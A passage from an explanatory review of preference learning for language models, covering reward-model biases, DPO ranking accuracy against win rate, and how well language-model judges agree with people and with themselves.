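The evidence on jargon is less clear. When only one response in a training pair used it, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, but people preferred the jargon version in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. The training labels may still have been right, because technical terms often come with expertise in ordinary responses, and annotators may have been choosing the expertise. The models could then have learned to reward the terms themselves, since the two seldom appeared separately in the data.

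The training labels don't seem to explain the models' preference for longer responses. Length was related to human choices in about the same way in the training pairs as in the rewritten ones, where people usually chose the shorter version. The preference must then have another source, such as the language model from which each reward model started.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) looked for faults in a reward model by testing it on its own training data. They compared two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both had learned from the same three datasets, and one had also learned from HH-RLHF. The researchers used both to score all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs.

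| First model's choice | Second model's choice | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | Matched the label | 48% |
| Contradicted the label | Matched the label | 26% |
| Contradicted the label | Contradicted the label | 18% |
| Matched the label | Contradicted the label | 8% |

The second model contradicted 26% of the labels. Revel and colleagues call this rate "alignment resistance". Their abstract gives it as the rate among pairs where a language model disagreed with the human label, but they calculated it over the whole dataset.

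The number alone doesn't show that the model failed to absorb what people wanted, as the word "resistance" suggests. If annotators agree only 63% of the time, as Wang and colleagues report for HH-RLHF, even the best general predictor would contradict at least 25% of the labels. The second model could contradict fewer only by memorising individual labels. Training also moved the scores in the intended direction. Other things being equal, the first model scored responses that GPT-4 Turbo classified as harmless 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the second scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquent writing fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

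To investigate why two reward models sometimes disagreed with human labels, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It found no difference in 73% of the pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both reward models had matched the label, but only 34% when both had contradicted it. Many of the contradicted labels may therefore be wrong. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models are all language models and may share biases. New human judgments on the contradicted pairs would show which explanation is right.

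The second model was also somewhat sensitive to tone. The researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that a correct choice would become wrong were 13% higher when the rewriting made the preferred response less positive in tone.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, to produce scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model's tendencies persist after this training. They studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

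In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study used psychologists' word lists and 54 versions of the questions. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. Before any reward training, the original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

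To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference, but a gap remained between each of these models and one based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Two existing reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may have helped preserve the difference.

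A likely explanation is that preference training changes a model mainly where the training pairs contain evidence. Few annotators compare "love" with "freedom", so the base model's tendencies can persist. The training labels wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, and a benchmark wouldn't detect it unless its pairs happened to involve the same values.

Christian and colleagues found that the two families differ, but not which is closer to people, because they didn't collect human answers to the same questions. Single-word answers are also very different from ordinary chatbot responses. Christian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which somewhat longer answers followed the same pattern, but call this evidence preliminary.

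Training different base models on the same pairs helps trace a fault to its source. A fault that appears in all the resulting reward models probably comes from the data, while one that appears in only a single model probably comes from its base model. The choice of base model can also affect how often a reward model agrees with people. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork on the same 26 million pairs, and both have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The Llama version matched 77.3% of the human votes in PPE, while the Qwen3 version matched 70.6%.

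## Whether trained language models rank responses as people do

Even when a reward model predicts people's choices well, the policy trained with it can depart from them. Ranking accuracy measures how often the policy itself gives a higher probability to the response people preferred than to the other one.

A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers multiply the probabilities of a response's tokens to get the probability of the whole response. They can do this for any text, including text the model would almost never write.

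Ranking accuracy differs from a reward model's pairwise accuracy because a policy's probabilities also reflect how likely each text was before preference training. In DPO, a response's implicit score depends on how much more likely the response has become than it was under the reference model. Suppose the reference model was 100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and training cuts this to 10 times. The preferred response now has the higher implicit score, which matches people's preference. But the policy still ranks the two responses wrongly, because it is 10 times as likely to write the rejected one.

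*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses the accuracy of the implicit scores. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive text drawn from the policy's probabilities, not from the implicit scores.

### Rankings close to chance

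Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 1,000 random examples from each dataset. Most preference-trained models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, where four people judged each pair, the four preference-trained models scored 53% or 54% with an adjustment for length and 40% to 42% without it.

For three of these models, the researchers also tested an earlier version that had not gone through preference training.

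| Model | Adjusted for length, before | Adjusted for length, after | Unadjusted, before | Unadjusted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.0% | 53.4% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 53.2% | 53.4% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 54.5% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |

No figure changed by more than 2 percentage points, so preference training hardly affected how these models ranked the pairs.

Disagreement among annotators is probably not the main reason for the low scores. On HH-RLHF, the three trained models scored 51% or 52% after adjustment for length, while the small reward model in the SEAL study matched 74% of that dataset's labels. However, that reward model was trained on the same labels, and many of the policies' developers haven't disclosed their training data.

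The datasets also differ in difficulty. On a set of synthetic instructions, most of the models scored above 90% after adjustment for length, and even GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 82%. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a ranking as correct only if it put all four responses in the right order. Random guessing would get this right about 4% of the time, and the preference-trained models scored between 2.5% and 3.5%.

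### Why length lowers the score

Every extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1, so long responses usually have much lower probabilities than short ones. Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 in the 53-word answer from the earlier example and 0.55 in the 356-word answer. The short answer is then about 10^76 times as likely as the long one, even though each of its words is less likely.

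If people tend to prefer the longer response, as Chen and colleagues note they usually do in preference data, a policy will rank many pairs wrongly for this reason alone, and its accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing. On AlpacaFarm, always picking the less probable response would have scored 58% to 60%, higher than any of the four models scored even after adjustment for length.

The adjustment replaces the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the short answer and 0.55 for the long one, so the ranking reverses. The adjusted figure is a fairer test of whether the preferred text is more natural by the model's probabilities, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write that text. A model generates responses from the unadjusted probabilities, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows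 how to draw responses from the adjusted ones.

### What perfect training would produce

DPO works with two ratios. The policy ratio is the probability of the preferred response divided by that of the rejected one under the policy, and the reference ratio is the same quantity under the reference model. For each pair, training minimises:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log(policy ratio / reference ratio))) )

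This is the Bradley–Terry loss from earlier, with the implicit scores in place of a reward model's scores. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two ratios are equal and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls whenever the policy ratio rises, even if that ratio stays below 1, which means the ranking is still wrong.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the training data reflect the true share of people who prefer each response, the earlier formula for the best possible policy applies to both DPO and RLHF, and takes the form:

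policy ratio = reference ratio × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

Here a is the share of people who prefer the first response, and β is the penalty strength. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer the first response, but the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the second. With β = 1, the policy ratio is 3/100, or 0.03, and the ranking stays wrong. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 3^10 / 100, or about 590, and the ranking is correct. The ranking becomes correct once β falls below about 0.24.

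A wrong ranking can be optimal under the training objective. At β = 1, a three-to-one preference can be too weak to justify moving far enough from the reference model to correct the ranking.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an ideal ranking accuracy, the score a model would have after perfect training. They used the AlpacaFarm dataset because it includes the individual votes. They didn't know the β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. At the median, ideal accuracy ranged from 73% to 98% with the length adjustment and from 93% to 99% without it. The models' actual scores were 19 to 59 percentage points lower, a difference they call the alignment gap.

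The size of this gap is doubtful. At β = 10, a three-to-one vote raises the reference ratio by only 12%, and a unanimous vote, entered as about 1,000 to 1, only doubles it. Without the length adjustment, the reference models ranked about 42% of the pairs correctly, yet the reported ideal accuracy for three of the four models never fell below 90%. Both figures can be right only if, in nearly half the pairs, the preferred response was between 50% and 100% as likely as the rejected one. That is hard to believe, because the probabilities of whole responses can differ by many powers of ten. The length-adjusted figures have another weakness, because the formula describes unadjusted probabilities.

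In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found a much lower ideal accuracy. They calculated that at β = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs would stay misranked even after perfect training, which implies an ideal accuracy of 54.5%.

This figure probably errs in the other direction. A reward model appears to have labelled the pairs, and the average gap between its scores was only about 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the better response 50.5% of the time with a gap that small. The calculation therefore treats people as almost evenly split on nearly every pair, and the 45.5% is close to the share that the reference model misranked to begin with. If three in four people preferred the winner of each pair, and the logarithms of the reference ratios followed a bell curve,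 a little over a third of the pairs would stay misranked. The ideal accuracy would still be far below the 99% that Chen and colleagues report for most of their models.

### Why DPO seldom reverses a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly during training. When the loss on new pairs was at its lowest, where developers would normally stop, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of those wrong rankings. The loss had fallen mostly because the policy favored the preferred response more strongly in pairs it already ranked correctly.

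The researchers prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to a threshold set by the reference model. If the reference ratio, the preferred response's probability divided by the rejected one's under the reference model, is 1/100 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.49. Real pairs are often much harder. In the data Yang and colleagues used, the logarithm of this ratio had a standard deviation of about 47, and a logarithm of −47 means that the rejected response is more than 10^20 times as likely as the preferred one. To reverse that ranking at β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to about 0.009.

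A pair of responses also influences training less as its loss falls. By the time the policy is about to reverse the pair's ranking, the pair's influence on each update has fallen to about 2% of its initial value, and other pairs may influence the policy more.

In principle, enough training could still reverse the ranking, because most datasets have one label per pair, and with no opposing label the loss keeps falling as the policy ratio rises. Chen and colleagues found substantial gains in ranking accuracy, but only long after the loss on new pairs had begun to rise. These experiments show that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs by the point where training usually stops. *FocalPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, overstates this result when it cites research from 2024 as showing that DPO cannot learn to correct them.

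Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives on any pair that a perfectly trained policy would misrank, since RLHF would leave the ranking wrong while DPO would keep training the policy to reverse it. This depends on the labels, because if the data contained votes for each response in the true proportions, DPO would have the same best policy as RLHF, given by the formula above, even on misranked pairs.

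Another experiment used DPO with deliberately poor reference models, which had first been trained to imitate rejected responses. Many misranked pairs moved toward the correct ranking but stopped just short of flipping. With a modified loss that requires a larger improvement, most of these pairs flipped.

*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports higher ranking accuracies, from 65% to 82%, for versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B trained with DPO and tested on UltraFeedback prompts and responses like those in training. AI systems labelled which responses were better, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. It is also unclear whether the figures are adjusted for response length. The paper defines ranking accuracy with unadjusted probabilities but treats the length-adjusted version as equivalent, which it isn't when the two responses differ in length.

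On the hard cases of RM-Bench, where the better response had the less attractive style, DPO models ranked only 13% to 19% of the pairs correctly. On the easy cases, where the better response also had the more attractive style, they ranked 90% to 92% correctly. Their probabilities seem to follow style much more closely than correctness.

### What users actually read

Users see only the responses a model writes, not the probabilities it assigns to other text. Suppose a model writes response A 0.1% of the time, response B 1% of the time, and response C otherwise. If people prefer A to B, the model ranks this pair wrongly. Yet almost 99% of users receive C, so their opinion of the model depends on how good C is.

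Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn this objection into a proof. They set two conditions for any evaluation based on preference data. If two models each write a single fixed response, the evaluation must favour a model more when people are more likely to prefer its response. The evaluation must also give each prompt and response a weight equal to how often it occurs. They prove that only one kind of evaluation meets both conditions:

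win rate = average probability that a person prefers the policy's response to an opponent's

The average covers the prompts of interest and the responses that both models write to them. The proof also holds for versions that first transform each probability, as long as higher probabilities still count for more. Ranking accuracy doesn't meet the second condition because it weights every pair in the dataset equally, even if the policy would hardly ever write either response.

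Both researchers also worked on the original study, and the two papers don't conflict. Chen and colleagues had already said they don't recommend using ranking accuracy to measure a model's quality. They note that a model could learn to rank pairs very well and still write poor text.

The second condition is disputable, though, because it makes the value of a mixture of responses equal to the average value of its parts, so variety can't raise a policy's value. In the earlier example, the policy that almost never wrote the long answer had a higher win rate than the one that matched the split in opinion, although both had perfect ranking accuracy on that pair.

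Human comparisons are expensive, so most of the studies here calculated win rates from a language model's judgments. A win rate depends on the opponent, so 25% against a strong model may be a better result than 60% against a weak one. Many researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both models had written responses of similar length.

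### Early agreement and later conflict

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At several points, they had the policy write 500 responses, which GPT-4 compared with the reference model's. Both measures rose at first. Later, as the policy moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on new pairs was still improving then, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

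In a second experiment, researchers trained nine models, each with a different weight on the reference ratio in the loss, from zero to twice the usual weight. The two measures moved in the same direction when the weight was at least 1.25 times the usual one. Models trained with less weight moved further from the reference model, and this relationship no longer held.

Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the probabilities of the two responses in each pair too far apart damages the writing ability the model had before preference training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The ratio rises from 1 to 50, so the loss improves and the ranking becomes correct. But the model now writes something else 99.5%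 of the time, up from 98%, and the loss doesn't measure the quality of that other text. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both responses.

RLHF partly protects against this because the reward model scores new responses that the policy generates during training, so the scores fall if those responses get worse in a way the reward model can detect. A reward model with the faults described earlier may not detect the decline.

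The evidence for a conflict between ranking accuracy and win rate comes from one small model, one dataset and a judge model's verdicts, and other experiments don't always find one. Deng and colleagues varied the setting β in their training method, where β doesn't control a penalty for departing from a reference model. Ranking accuracy and length-controlled win rate both peaked at around β = 3, then fell. The two measures agreed less closely when they compared different methods. On one version of Llama-3-8B, their method had a slightly lower ranking accuracy than another method, SimPO (77.3% against 78.1%), but a higher win rate (26.4% against 22.0%).

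Yang and colleagues' results suggest that correcting wrong rankings helps most when the reference model is poor. With the deliberately poor reference models, models trained with the modified loss had length-controlled win rates of 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for ordinary DPO. With the normal reference model, the win rates were 26.6% for the modified loss and 25.1% for DPO. But the modified loss changes more than the rankings, so the corrected rankings may not be the only reason for the gains.

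Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. They recommend measuring the win rates of several versions saved during DPO training and keeping the best one. Training a model directly to raise its win rate avoids this problem in theory, but in their experiments such methods did worse than expected because they were hard to optimise.

### Which question each measure answers

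| Measure | What researchers compare with people's choices | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy of a reward model | Its scores for two existing responses | Has the reward model learned which response people prefer? |
| Accuracy of DPO's implicit scores | Changes in the two responses' probabilities since the reference model | Has training moved the policy in the right direction? |
| Ranking accuracy | The policy's probabilities for the two responses | Is the policy more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one? |
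| Win rate | New responses from the policy and an opponent | Do people prefer what the policy writes? |

The low ranking accuracies of Llama 2 and Zephyr therefore show that preference training barely changed how the models rank texts written by people and other models, not that people disliked the models' own responses.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how well a model judges responses when asked to. Chen and colleagues warn that poor rankings could cause harm when language models judge other models' responses or help to train themselves. But a judge model reads both responses together and names the better one, and it may choose the response it would have been less likely to write.

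## Language models as judges in place of people

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model judge which of two responses is better. Almost any chatbot can do this with written instructions, whereas a reward model must first be trained on preference pairs.

### How a judge model works

Driss and colleagues used a typical prompt to collect verdicts from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the model a user's request and two responses, and told it to take the user's perspective and judge helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it applied, creativity. The model had to choose A or B and couldn't declare a tie. Other developers allow ties, supply a detailed list of what to reward, or ask for a separate score for each response.

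Judges can favour a response because of its position, so developers often ask twice and swap the order the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, they can record a tie, discard the pair, or average the probabilities that the judge gave each response. Swapping cancels the bias, but if a judge always picks the first response, every pair would be a tie and the results wouldn't show which response is better.

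A judge's verdicts can replace human ones in evaluation, as in most of the win rates in the previous section, or in training, as GPT-4's scores did in UltraFeedback. Driss and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 45,000 human votes had a lower loss on new pairs than one trained on 110,000 Gemini verdicts, and that adding the Gemini verdicts to the human votes didn't help. The mixture did better than the human votes alone only when the researchers gave each training pair its own weight, chosen using a smaller set of trusted labels.

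Some studies use language models both as the judges and as the source of the preferences being predicted. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and used its preferences in place of people's. They then trained a program to combine the scores of ten judges. The program explained 58% of the variation in these preferences, compared with 50% for a simple average of the scores. This result shows how well judges can predict another model's imitation of people's preferences, which may be quite different from what people prefer.

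### Agreement with people

The usual reference point for judge models is the MT-Bench study of 2023. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support from chatbots, reports that people in that study agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties counted as verdicts and 81% of the time when ties were excluded. By the earlier formula, 81% agreement puts the accuracy ceiling between 81% and about 89%. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench matched people 79% to 85% of the time, about as often as another person would. This is weak evidence about harder or newer material, because the benchmark compares chatbots from 2023 and its human verdicts have been public long enough that newer judges may have trained on them.

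In a much larger comparison, Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge 155,577 pairs of responses from Arena, all from conversations with a single message in which the user had picked a winner. The model matched the user's choice 68.1% of the time.

With so many pairs, chance hardly affects this figure, but how good it is depends on how often two Arena users would agree about the same pair. If they agree 57% of the time, the judge could already be as accurate as possible. If they agree 81% of the time, as people did in MT-Bench, it is at least 13 points below the maximum. These data can't show how often users agree, because each pair has only one vote. The best Skywork reward model matched 79.8% of the votes in PPE, another sample from Arena. Unless leaked test answers inflated that score, the judge probably has room to improve.

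Four other papers report how well people agreed with each other and how well the judge agreed with them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the annotators and the judge decided whether a chatbot's response broke a written rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers conversations about dementia care, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) covers the persuasiveness of arguments, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) covers suggestions for improving the design of software.

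| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people | What the judge had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a response breaks a rule | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | Individual annotators |
| Comparing dementia-care conversations | Kappa 0.52 | 81.3% (kappa 0.64) | Majority of three annotators |
| Picking the more persuasive argument | 56.0% | 72.0% | Majority of annotators |
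| Assessing design suggestions | Kappa 0.724 | Kappa 0.591 | Majority of annotators |

Only *EUDAIMONIA* reports two figures that can be compared directly, since both are for individual annotators. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people 2 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another, but the study used only 90 responses, so the gap could be due to chance. The study also tested how they applied a written rule, which is a different task from choosing the response one likes better.

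In the other studies, the judge had to match a majority verdict, which is usually easier than matching one person. A fairer test is whether the judge matches the majority as often as one more annotator would. In the dementia-care study, the judge's accuracy and kappa imply that chance agreement was about 48%, so two annotators must have agreed on roughly 75% of the pairs. If ties are ignored, a fourth annotator would match the majority of the other three between 75% and 81% of the time. The judge's 81.3% is therefore about what another person might achieve, even though its kappa is much higher than the kappa between annotators.

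The persuasion judge agreed with the majority more often than a typical person would. It matched the majority 72% of the time, whereas an additional annotator can match it at most 67% of the time on average when people agree only 56% of the time. The researchers also removed one annotator at a time and compared that person with the judge. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the judge agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the removed annotator did. The judge could be better than a person at predicting the majority without being better at judging persuasion, because a person asked for her own opinion isn't trying to predict everyone else's.

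On design suggestions, the judge did worse than the experts. GPT-5.4 at first gave favourable verdicts in 43% of the cases where the human verdict was unfavourable. Adding a sentence asking for conservative judgments raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The paper divides 0.591 by the experts' kappa of 0.724 and reports that the judge reached 82% of the human ceiling. That percentage is too high, because an expert would probably agree with the majority more often than with a single colleague.

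Language models can be poor judges even when people agree with one another. The nine annotators in Tiwari's study gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, but the two small language models tested as judges matched the average human scores poorly.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they always err on the same pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, eight judges agreed on 69% to 73% of the items. Their majority vote matched people less well than Qwen3-8B, a single small model trained on human preferences. In *MindTailor*, pairs of judges picked the same winner 82% to 91% of the time when neither declared a tie. Agreement at that level shows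 that the judges share a standard, which may not be the one people use.

### Tests of logical consistency

Researchers can also check a judge's verdicts for contradictions without collecting human labels. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defined tests for three properties.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Order invariance | Swapping the responses doesn't change the winner | The judge picks the short answer when it comes first, but the long answer when that comes first |
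| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Negation invariance | Asking which response is worse gives the opposite answer to asking which is better | The judge names the short answer both times |

The scores for order invariance and negation invariance are the shares of comparisons that meet the requirement. For transitivity, the researchers draw random sets of K responses and calculate:

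transitivity score = sets without a cycle / all sets drawn

The score depends heavily on K, the number of responses. Three responses allow eight combinations of verdicts, and six of them contain no cycle, so a judge that chooses at random would score 75%. Five responses allow 1,024 combinations, and only 120 contain no cycle, so the same judge would score about 12%. This judge would score 50% on the other two tests.

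A bias can also produce a high transitivity score. A judge that always picks the first response has an order invariance of zero. But if the responses always appear in the same order, its verdicts form a consistent ranking and its transitivity is 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 as judges of the coherence of summaries. Transitivity for sets of five ranged from 83% to 96%, order invariance from 53% to 78%, and negation invariance from 49% to 85%. These figures are now out of date, and some newer judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have very little position bias.

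On this task, all ten models became less transitive when asked to reason before giving a verdict. GPT-3.5's transitivity fell from 83% to 63%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models applied different standards in different comparisons when they wrote out their reasoning.

Transitivity matters most when a developer uses a judge to rank many responses. If A beat B and B beat C, a sorting program saves time by ranking A above C without comparing them. Phi-3-mini matched human verdicts slightly less often than GPT-3.5 (65.6% against 66.3%), but its verdicts were more transitive. When verdicts were averaged over both orders of presenting each pair, Phi-3-mini's rankings correlated slightly better with people's (0.38 against 0.36).

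Training can make a judge more consistent without bringing it closer to human judgments. Liu and colleagues took human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of the labels at random. They then ranked the summaries by wins and losses and replaced the labels with ones that followed the ranking, so the labels couldn't contradict one another. They trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data, and on a third version that also included questions about which summary was worse.

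| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order invariance | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Labels from the ranking | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Labels from the ranking, with "worse" questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Negation invariance rose by 27 percentage points, while agreement with people stayed about the same.

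### Choices and prices that conflict

A judge can pass all of these tests and still give answers that don't fit together, because the tests ignore how much better one option is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, published in August 2026, tested amounts as well. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, read a description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. Some questions asked for the highest price the user would pay for one item. Others presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the price of B would have to change to make the user indifferent. If one set of dollar values lies behind all the answers, then:

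change in B's price = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

Suppose a model's answers imply that a user would pay up to $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop, and the listed prices are $350 and $280. The direct flight is worth $50 more than it costs and the other is worth $20 more, so the only consistent answer is that the price of the direct flight could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between the two.

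The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the values that came closest to reproducing its average answers. They did this separately for nine combinations of user and product. For five models, the gap between the answers and the best fit was larger than chance could explain in all nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it was larger in only four. That doesn't necessarily mean Qwen was more consistent, since its answers about hotels were further from the best fit than any other model's. Its answers probably varied more between repetitions, which makes a contradiction harder to establish.

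Even with the best values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. But the contradictions seldom changed which option the model preferred. Across 48 pairs of offers, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options in only one case for GPT-5.5 and six for Claude Opus 4.8. The contradictions therefore matter less for a system that only chooses between options than for one that relies on the amounts. The test assumes that price can simply be subtracted from value, which may not hold for a user on a tight budget. The researchers did not ask people the same questions.

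Reversals were much more common in an experiment with gambles designed to provoke them. It used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, and followed the studies that had found preference reversals in people. Each of 28 main pairs contained a safer bet with a small prize and a riskier bet with a large one. In separate calls, the models chose between the bets and set a selling price for each. For each pair, the inconsistency rate was:

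inconsistency = c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

Here c is how often the model chose the safer bet, and v is how often it priced that bet higher. A model that chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time has a rate of 59%.

With reasoning at its lowest setting, the models contradicted themselves in 48.4% of cases on average, close to the 50% that random answers would produce. But the direction of the contradictions was not random. The models chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. At the highest reasoning setting, these figures fell to 25.4% and 5.3%, for a total of 30.7%. Contradictions were rare when one bet was plainly better than the other, so the models could compare bets.

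As with people, asking about price may lead the models to give more weight to the larger prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. The results come from bets and flights rather than chatbot responses, but they are a reason to check whether a judge that scores responses one at a time would also choose the higher-scoring one when shown both.

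### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that cycles can arise when a model switches among several consistent rankings. Researchers often treat cycles as random noise around a single ranking instead. In the earlier example of a Condorcet cycle, Ana, Bob and Carla each had a consistent ranking of three colours. A model that answered like each of them a third of the time would prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red, each two-thirds of the time.

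The researchers had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time. If its choices came from a single ranking with random noise, it would pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

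Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(A over B) = sum over k of w_k × [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(r_A,k − r_B,k))) ]

In the mixture, each ranking k has its own scores, w_k is how often the language model uses that ranking, and α_k is how often it picks at random while using it. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. It needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 4 31B, it needed one for the dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

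Some of these rankings are hard to interpret as competing values. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people. That question has one correct answer, so the rankings are more likely to be different ways of being wrong. The mixture also leaves some cycles unexplained. Gemma 3 12B's answers needed only one ranking for three of the four tasks, but still violated the rule on all of them.

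Switching between rankings can't by itself explain the contradictions about flights and hotels either. If a model drew one of several consistent sets of dollar values for each call, at the same rates for every question, its average answers would fit a single set, the average of those sets. No single set fitted, so the kind of question must have affected the values the models applied.

### Noise and priorities in peer review

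A judge can apply its values consistently and still apply different values from people. Kitch and Shah measured inconsistency and difference from people separately, using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. They compared about 27,900 reviews by people with about as many by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.1 70B, all of the same papers. Each review rated a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 to 10.

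For each type of reviewer, Kitch and Shah estimated the function that best predicts the overall rating from the three scores. They required only that a higher score never lowers the predicted rating. They measured each type's noise as the average squared difference between its actual and predicted ratings. They measured its distance from human priorities as the average squared difference between its predicted ratings and those of the human function.

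| Reviewer | Noise | Distance from human priorities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |
| People | 1.251 | Not applicable |

GPT-4o's noise was about a quarter of the human level. Taking square roots converts the figures to points on the rating scale. GPT-4o's ratings were typically 0.6 points from its own function, but that function was about 1 point from the human one. GPT-4o weighed the criteria consistently, but differently from the reviewers. The human noise figure combines ratings from many people who may weigh the criteria differently, so it doesn't show that individual reviewers were less consistent than GPT-4o.

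Averaging several ratings reduces noise but not distance. One GPT-4o rating has an expected squared error of about 1.29 against the human function (0.321 from noise and 0.971 from distance), almost the same as the 1.25 for one human rating. If the noise is independent across ratings, averaging four reduces the error to 0.31 for humans but only to 1.05 for GPT-4o, and averaging more GPT-4o ratings cannot bring it below 0.97.

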